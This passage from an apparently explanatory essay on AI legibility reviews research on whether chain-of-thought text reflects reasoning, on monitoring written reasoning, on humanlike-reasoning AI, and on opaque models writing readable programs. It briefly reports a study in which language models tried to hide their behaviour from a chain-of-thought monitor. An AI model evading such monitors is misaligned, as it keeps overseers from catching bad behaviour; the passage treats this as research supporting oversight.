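Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues go further in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), objecting to treating this text as thought at all. Some of their evidence comes from small networks trained to solve mazes, with the steps of a search algorithm written out before each solution. Networks trained on steps from unrelated mazes did about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and sometimes better. The text before an answer can therefore help a network even when its apparent meaning is unrelated to the problem.

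This is good evidence that text can be useful without meaning what it seems to mean. It is weaker evidence about large models that reason in English, because they learned from text in which people's words usually bear on their conclusions. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a partial defense of monitoring written reasoning in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). A model can answer an easy question without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may be only a justification. On tasks hard enough that the models needed the written steps, they had much more trouble hiding what they were doing from a monitor and generally needed substantial help to do it.

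Written reasoning is therefore useful for catching some kinds of bad behavior, especially on hard tasks, but it doesn't provide step legibility in the sense that a Soar trace does. A Soar trace records the rules that actually fired, whereas someone still has to check whether the reason a language model gives for choosing an answer is true.

### AI that reasons as its users do

*We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods that Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, calls for accurate systems that reason similarly to their users and report their reasoning faithfully, especially for high-stakes decisions. It reviews evidence that such systems are easier to understand and more trustworthy. It also presents new survey data in which many users called similar reasoning "essential" when an AI's reasons matter to them.

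The survey is evidence about what people want, and perhaps about which systems they would adopt, but it is not evidence that they would understand a humanlike system better. Researchers could test that by giving people two equally accurate systems, only one of which reasons like a person, and asking them to predict each system's mistakes. Measuring trust wouldn't be enough, since people might trust a familiar style of reasoning even when it is wrong.

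The researchers would also have to establish that the first system reasons like its users. Centaur's success at predicting people's choices shows that giving similar answers isn't enough to establish this. Users also differ from one another, and a doctor and a patient may reason differently about the same treatment. The physicians who worked with MYCIN often couldn't explain why their own rules were correct.

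### Readable programs written by unreadable models

Another proposal, which AI safety researchers have debated online since 2023, is to use opaque models as programmers. People would run and inspect only the programs the model wrote. Supporters note that a large team of experts took about four years to build IBM's Watson, the question-answering system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* They say a fleet of AI programmers could do the equivalent of 1,000 years of work on such a system in a weekend. They would also accept somewhat worse performance in exchange for a program people can understand.

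A skeptic replied that interesting tasks have too many exceptions. To judge whether a film review is positive, for example, a program has to handle sarcasm, comparisons and faint praise. A model could keep adding a rule for each case, but the resulting set of special cases might still fail on the next review. Supporters answered that the program doesn't have to be an expert system, as long as it is transparent.

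Unlike the older systems, such a program wouldn't need to imitate human reasoning, and its author could work on it for as long as anyone was willing to pay. Lack of time to write enough rules would no longer be an excuse. The finished program might still not be legible as a whole, and if it used a neural network for the difficult parts, the legibility problem would remain in that network.

To make their case, supporters would need a program that performs nearly as well as a learned system on a practical task. They would then have to test whether people who had no part in writing it could predict its output in new cases, find planted faults and make changes without breaking it. Yuan and colleagues measured whether their generated rules worked and how quickly, but not whether a reader would notice that the rule "reject empty when full" actually checks for an empty jug.
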